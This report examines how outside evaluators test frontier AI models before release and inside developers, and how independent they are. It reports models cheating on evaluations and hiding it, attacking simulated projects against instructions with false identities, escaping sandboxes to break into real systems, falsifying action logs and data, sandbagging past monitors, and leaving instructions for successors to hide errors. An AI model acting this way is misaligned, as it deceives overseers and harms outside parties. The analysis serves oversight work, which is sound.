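Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which METR needed most. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

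Although its own measurement failed, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable, since a sudden jump far beyond the trend would probably have appeared in those scores too. But it meant that METR relied partly on evidence from the company under review.

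OpenAI gave METR generous access by the standards of the field. METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual refusals, and read the model's raw chain of thought. It worked through an API, not inside OpenAI's own systems, and did not state how long it had access. OpenAI offered a preview of the model before its general release, so outside findings could have affected the wider launch, but METR did not report that they did. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It understood this as a check for confidential material and said its conclusions had not changed as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

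METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI detected incidents in its own use of the model and shared them. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought a traditional review before release could not determine whether a low incident count reflected good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour, because telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

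According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model that UK AISI tested on its cyber evaluations tried to cheat in at least some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. An evaluator who reads only the final scores would miss this, so someone also has to read the transcripts.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its instructions

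Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions. It gave the model difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and the software tools, so Astra could not reach any real system. The filters that normally block cyberattacks were off.

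OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. In some runs it created false identities to deceive the projects' developers. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number of runs with attacks fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Clearer instructions therefore prevented most of the behaviour, which is useful for careful operators, but many users will write vague instructions.

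UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, with a rate higher than the system card's. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card appeared, which may explain the difference. The difference between the system card's rate and UK AISI's doesn't show that the model had become worse.

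OpenAI's own testing had the opposite result. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had both models continue each one from the same point, with a language model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI sampled ordinary office work and UK AISI chose a situation that had led to trouble with earlier models. An outside reviewer who had only repeated OpenAI's tests would have missed the problem UK AISI found.

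OpenAI included a summary of UK AISI's findings in the system card on 3 September, the day of the release, and the fuller account followed almost four weeks later. The findings did not stop the release, and OpenAI mentioned no resulting changes and did not say how long UK AISI had access. UK AISI noted that OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but thought users might also need to isolate and monitor the model.

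### What a clean result leaves open

A shorter test could have missed the 0.4% rate. If a reviewer had run the clearer instructions 100 times instead of 500, the chance of seeing no attack would have been 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%.

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that a reviewer sees no failures in 100 independent runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. A model that fails about 3% of the time would therefore pass such a test about one time in twenty, so a reviewer who sees no failures can rule out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of runs without a failure gives approximately the same limit. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a reviewer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

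For a model with millions of users, a 3% failure rate could mean tens of thousands of failures a day if users met the same conditions as the test. Usually they would not, and running one scenario a hundred times gives reviewers a lot of evidence about that scenario but very little about others.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the estimated upper limit on its falsification rate under those instructions at 0.015%. Apollo did not consider these low rates substantial evidence about how well aligned the model was, because it had tested for only three days and Astra had often written in its reasoning that it was probably in a test.

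### Evaluation awareness

Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. OpenAI found the same trend in its replayed coding tasks, where Astra's reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work from which OpenAI took the tasks.

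A model may behave well because it recognises the test. OpenAI tried to allow for this by looking only at tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This helps, but a model can be aware of a test without writing that down. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra, and expects later models will always be aware of tests unless developers change course.

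Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly recognized that they were simulated, UK AISI's results would be much weaker evidence about real situations. UK AISI was unwilling to rely on this explanation. In earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then taken forbidden actions against real systems.

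More realistic tests would reduce the problem, but they are hard to build and can be dangerous. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Later, during a routine evaluation on a cyber range, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reports that UK AISI had turned on live internet access to bring the agents' conditions closer to a human attacker's, and had disabled the filters on OpenAI's model. These changes made the test more informative but also made an accident more likely. Of the 19 events that UK AISI identified, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models.

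### Tests that models outgrow

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had much stronger defences than The Last Ones. UK AISI had not built in a route through them, so the models had to find their own way to administrative control of the fictional company's research systems.

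Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended its other run early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

When two models both succeed every time, a test can't rank them by success rate, but they may still differ in speed and price. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave some doubt about reliability. By the same reasoning as for a clean safety test, they rule out only success rates below about 78%, with 95% confidence.

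The result doesn't mean that these models can break into any company. A setup error let them start with more access than UK AISI intended. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well with the simulation, nobody was watching for intruders, and the models' safeguards were disabled. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

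UK AISI published these results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the model went on sale with stricter safeguards (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). It is unclear whether UK AISI's result prompted those safeguards.

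Other tests are not yet saturated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's tests. A reviewer who used only those tests would have missed that the newer version was much faster and cheaper on Zero Energy.

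Evaluators also disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's progress in biology. OpenAI found little in its own tests, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mix of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed. That is possible, but the three groups used different tests, so they may also have measured different skills. Reviewers can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, which is a good reason to use more than one evaluator.

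### Effort, time and later changes

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more computing power. If the evaluator does this badly, the model looks safer than it is.

The computing budget alone can determine the result. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. UK AISI had stopped some older models at 10 million tokens on its earlier range, a limit that would have ended a typical Zero Energy run long before it succeeded. UK AISI therefore describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on them, and a determined attacker might have all three.

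Time limits have a similar effect. In Apollo's three days, an evaluator doing one run at a time could have finished only one typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, and twelve would have taken about three weeks. Running them in parallel helps if the developer provides enough capacity, but people still need time to read the transcripts, notice something odd and design a new test for it. UK AISI's follow-up experiments on Astra continued after the system card appeared.

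The system may also change after the reviewer has finished. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects, so any earlier test of its safeguards would have covered a different version. OpenAI also planned to give a small group of approved users a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals, and findings about the standard version would not apply to that one.

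Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, continuous automated checks on the rest, and a fresh review after a major release or serious incident. For a review before release, the simplest version would be a list of changes that require a new test, such as a new checkpoint, a weaker filter or access to new tools.

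### What "no serious risk found" means

In an earlier report, METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" over its predecessor. The verdict covered only two dangers, the automation of AI research and models that copy themselves and operate beyond anyone's control. It was not a general certificate of safety, because METR had not judged whether the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. METR also assumed that OpenAI had made no changes to the model's design, training incentives or tools that would affect the two risks it did consider. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

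A verdict of this kind means that the reviewer looked for certain dangers in one version of a model and did not find enough evidence of them. How reassuring that is depends on how hard the reviewer looked. If skilled people had months, a large budget and a version of the model that does not refuse requests, their failure to find a danger is fairly strong evidence that it is absent or rare. The same verdict is much weaker evidence if they had three days and a model that often recognises when it is being tested. Neither review shows that the model is safe in situations nobody tested, or that its safeguards will still work next month.

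Tests before release are better at giving grounds for delay than at proving that a release is safe, because it is easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. A single completed attack on The Last Ones was enough to establish that Mythos Preview could carry one out. If every attempt had failed, reviewers still could not have ruled out a later success.

Even a clear finding of dangerous ability doesn't settle whether a developer should release the model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It released the model after requiring safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Whether the release was acceptable depended mainly on how well those safeguards worked, which a test with the filters switched off cannot measure.

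## Why have developers offered to let evaluators work inside the company, and what has come of it?

Developers use a new model in their own work well before they release it. A reviewer with only API access can't see how the company monitors or restrains the model during this internal use. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By early December, six people from METR had roughly the same access as an employee at Anthropic. OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms than its chief executive had promised.

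### Why release can be too late

Outside testing has mostly happened shortly before launch. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before deployment. Testing at that stage is well timed for dangers that begin when the public gets a model, but too late for anything the model does while only the company's staff are using it.

Developers let models write code, run experiments, and help to train, test and monitor other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that these internal agents may have fewer guardrails than the public product. The agents may also have access to model weights and production code, and be able to start training runs. A model that sabotaged a safety test could do lasting damage even if the company never released it.

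Several incidents during companies' own testing in 2026 illustrated this concern. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations from misconfigured test machines. In August, press reports described a similar case at Meta.

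METR had already studied what models might do inside the companies that build them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when the companies release models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic could all start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they pursue goals of their own, such as getting more computing power. Starting such a small deployment is much easier than sustaining it while the company tries to stop it.

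Some of these risks depend on systems that outsiders cannot test through an interface, such as a company's internal monitoring. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored. Even if accurate, that figure leaves out the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which ran without the monitors that read models' reasoning. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

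Training is just as hard to see from outside. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Anthropic has reported that a technical error let a model's written reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, making its chain of thought a less reliable guide to what it is doing. A reviewer who saw only the finished model would have found it very hard to discover either problem.

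Many safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe outside observers in OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. They might have, depending on what they were monitoring. METR had a researcher inside Anthropic in March, working on a different system, and Anthropic's models still broke into three organisations later in the year.

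### How an embedded assessment would work

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or its senior alignment researchers. Specifying these roles helps because an "employee" could otherwise be someone who sees very little.

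Working on site can also be more secure than working remotely. Evaluators can use the company's own devices in a locked room, whereas someone could steal the credentials they would use to connect over the internet. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work roughly this way at the banks they examine.

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle in advance.

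| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | At least these three areas |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with a specific reason for any refusal |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
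| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, information security, evaluator independence, legal protections | Agreement on all four beforehand |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
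| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government |

Continuous assessment is recommended because the systems change often. A developer updates its monitoring whenever it finds new uses for its agents, so findings from a visit in March may be out of date by June. Evaluators who are always present can also check whether a fix worked.

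To assess monitoring, evaluators would ask whether it covers the agents' important actions and recognises harmful ones, and whether anyone reviews the warnings in time. Many monitors check actions only afterwards, when the harm may already be done. Security controls have to work even if monitoring fails, so evaluators would test whether agents can leave their sandboxes or obtain passwords and computing power that their tasks don't require. To assess alignment, they would look for behaviour such as deception throughout a model's life, including during training.

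The developer would keep a narrow right to redact sensitive information. It could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators could say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress.

### What it would cost

Charnock and colleagues concede that evaluators working on site will learn more trade secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident, such as by overhearing a conversation. They suggest supervising evaluators, having them use company devices, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With such a rule, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee who can join a rival immediately.

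Evaluators may also find misconduct or broken promises, and a court could force them to hand over what they know. A US court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will largely have to accept the risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass the company would be worth little. But they also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company could use such a clause to hide the worst findings, so evaluators would at least need the right to announce that it had withdrawn.

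The drawback of embedding most relevant to pre-release review is the staff time it takes. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and they may have to take people off pre-launch testing to do it. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits of embedding substantially outweigh the drawbacks, but their judgement is tentative because it is based on experience in other industries and two brief pilots.

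### The first visits

METR sent one person, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. He attacked part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to 4o4 AI's summary of METR's account, the visit was meant to find weaknesses that internal testing might miss and to learn how to place outside evaluators inside a developer. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version. METR's public account does not mention any test of whether Anthropic's staff reviewed the monitors' warnings properly.

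The purpose was different at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how the agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to go through, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits.

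Being on site helped the investigators ask how OpenAI had put the data together and request a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their actions, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

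METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, apparently as a separate exercise. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions independently.

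The monitoring exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses that the companies had not known about. METR thought one of the weaknesses at Anthropic would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is good evidence that on-site access can reveal things API access cannot. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this, as an evaluator with continuous access could have.

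### The September pledges

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they announce, and he promised an ongoing arrangement. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said they broadly supported the approach.

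The companies had practical reasons for making these promises. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an evaluator who prevented a similar incident could save it a lot of money. Companies also present outside evaluators as a way to make AI development safe without slowing it down, which appeals to developers facing calls to slow down and may explain why they made the pledges so readily.

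Negotiating the details was harder. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. To judge the risk, an evaluator needs some of the information that a developer most wants to hide from rivals, such as how quickly its research is progressing and why.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would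 with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The first two exclusions seem unlikely to hide much about catastrophic risk. The third could matter, because a new architecture might give a model more control over its written reasoning and make it harder to monitor. Charnock and colleagues list this among the things embedded evaluators could measure.

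Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is building two lower tiers, in which evaluators do one of the following:

- carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish it;
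- receive more information and publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

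Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026)). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the company's documents and to leave important things unread. His company sells security services, but the concern is sound, since the investigation at OpenAI more than doubled in length while dealing with a single incident.

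On 5 November, METR published the first major report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about double speed.

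Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up in its research below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two but called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement would have left a reader more confident than Anthropic was, though it was not false. Only an outsider with access to the private report could have pointed this out.

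But the public could check little of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret it. Because of the redactions, outside experts could not offer their own interpretations.

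As in METR's review of the August risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow, predefined categories it announced in October. METR may have agreed to these terms before the new arrangement applied. If so, its later reports should contain more evidence.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and linked them to its commitments under September's White House accord. It offered the evaluators "deep access". Depending on the assessment, that could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible staff, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The work would focus on models during training and internal use.

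METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can sample checkpoints from the run, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring results. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but were still discussing its scope in mid-November.

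Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They will publish some of what they learn, but their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent judgement of them.

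Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release (Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026)). Of the work in the four agreements, this study bears most directly on release decisions. Even if a company's tests are excellent, it can ignore the results when it releases a model, and outside testing would not reveal that.

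### Apollo's assessment in detail

Apollo has published the fullest terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine *subversion*, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions or weakening the controls on itself and its successors. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
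3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

To check the claim about training, Apollo can examine relevant code and data, and the rewards and available reasoning from reinforcement learning runs. It can also query intermediate checkpoints, which might show when a worrying behaviour first appeared. To check the claim about internal use, it will have access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged.

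The claims depend on one another. If OpenAI could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record from internal use would mean very little, because successful attempts might have gone unrecorded. Evaluation awareness could also weaken any good results under the second claim. Both concerns are realistic, since OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to do so, can deliberately underperform in tests without alerting monitors designed to catch this.

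Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal deployment and detectability. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

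The access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee therefore could not use this arrangement to raise a concern without the company knowing.

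Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the logs for that week, it can check them and publish the finding. If the week falls outside the agreed period, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

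This rule has some justification, since employees can be mistaken and a casual remark may mislead out of context. The right to disclose a refusal also gives OpenAI an incentive to confirm true statements. But readers could not tell whether the missing information was trivial or alarming.

Apollo did not say when the work would start. Even if it began on the day of the announcement, the four months would not end until mid-March 2027.

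### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Critics saw a large gap between the November terms and what Altman had said in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other. Von Arx values conversations with staff because outsiders can learn from them what they have failed to ask about.

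OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

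Comparing the two best-documented arrangements makes the disagreement easier to judge.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before others can talk in substance |
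| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | No veto; redactions that METR can criticise | Two reports; redactions whose effects Apollo can explain |

Ahmad's reply is fair but incomplete. Outsiders have rarely seen training data, rewards and intermediate checkpoints, and these may be enough to settle some of Apollo's questions. But an employee can usually investigate any surprising result and ask any colleague about it, while Apollo has to stay within topics agreed in advance. So OpenAI has given specialist access to selected subjects, which is valuable but less than Altman promised.

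The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because OpenAI had several examples to follow, though none is an official standard. Charnock and colleagues had published recommendations in September, the AI Evaluator Forum had outlined minimum conditions, and METR had proposed terms in mid-October that included private interviews with staff. Anthropic had also been running a broader arrangement for a month.

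The more persuasive view is that this is a first phase. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access only after METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and Rein had spent three weeks at the company. OpenAI might reasonably want to start with limited projects too, though it had already hosted METR and Redwood twice during the summer. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, but said a truly independent assessment would require the access an employee has, including to records a developer might prefer to hide.

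Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, partly because OpenAI made them voluntarily, and thought it had chosen credible partners. He also concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He was troubled that OpenAI cited the White House accord but not the September pledge, which made the agreements look like a retreat to a weaker promise. OpenAI has given no date for wider access, so the best early test will be whether it lets METR or Apollo go beyond the agreed topics when they ask.

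### Other developers

Support from other companies had been less specific. Musk and Nadella endorsed the general idea in September without naming an evaluator or agreeing on what it could see. Google DeepMind and Meta had let METR test internal models for its spring risk report, but METR needed each company's approval to disclose that company's private information. The White House accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed did not require them to give anyone the same access as an employee.

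## Can a reviewer be independent of the company it reviews?

A reviewer can be independent of a developer in one respect but not another. METR took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but it could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it. A reviewer with complete access might still soften its findings if the developer paid it. Independence is easier to check when it is divided into six separate questions.

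| Question | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | Fees, gifts, free computing power and any other contracts between the two organisations |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Whether the developer tried others first, and whether it can reject individual reviewers |
| Who sets the scope? | The gap between what the evaluator asked to examine and what it got |
| Who controls access? | The number of days, the versions of the model, and the documents and staff available |
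| Who decides what the public reads? | The permitted reasons for redaction and delay, and the evaluator's right to object |
| Who may hire the reviewers afterwards? | Waiting periods, shareholdings and job offers |

By early December 2026, some evaluators had become fairly independent in their funding and had won better publication rights, but developers still largely decided who reviewed them, what the reviewers examined and for how long.

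### Who pays

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from using some of the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. It admits that this benefit and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. Access to unreleased models is probably the stronger incentive, because an evaluator that specialises in them has nothing to study if developers stop inviting it. A developer can therefore punish a harsh report by denying access, even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

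CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. These figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. If donors paid the $71 million evenly over five years, METR would receive about $14.2 million a year, only slightly more than it received in 2024.

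Even with more money, the number of qualified people grows slowly. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. The six people it placed at Anthropic would be more than 12% of METR's staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

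For-profit evaluators are growing too. CNBC reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But Vals mainly builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries, so its growth adds few people who can judge whether a model might escape human control.

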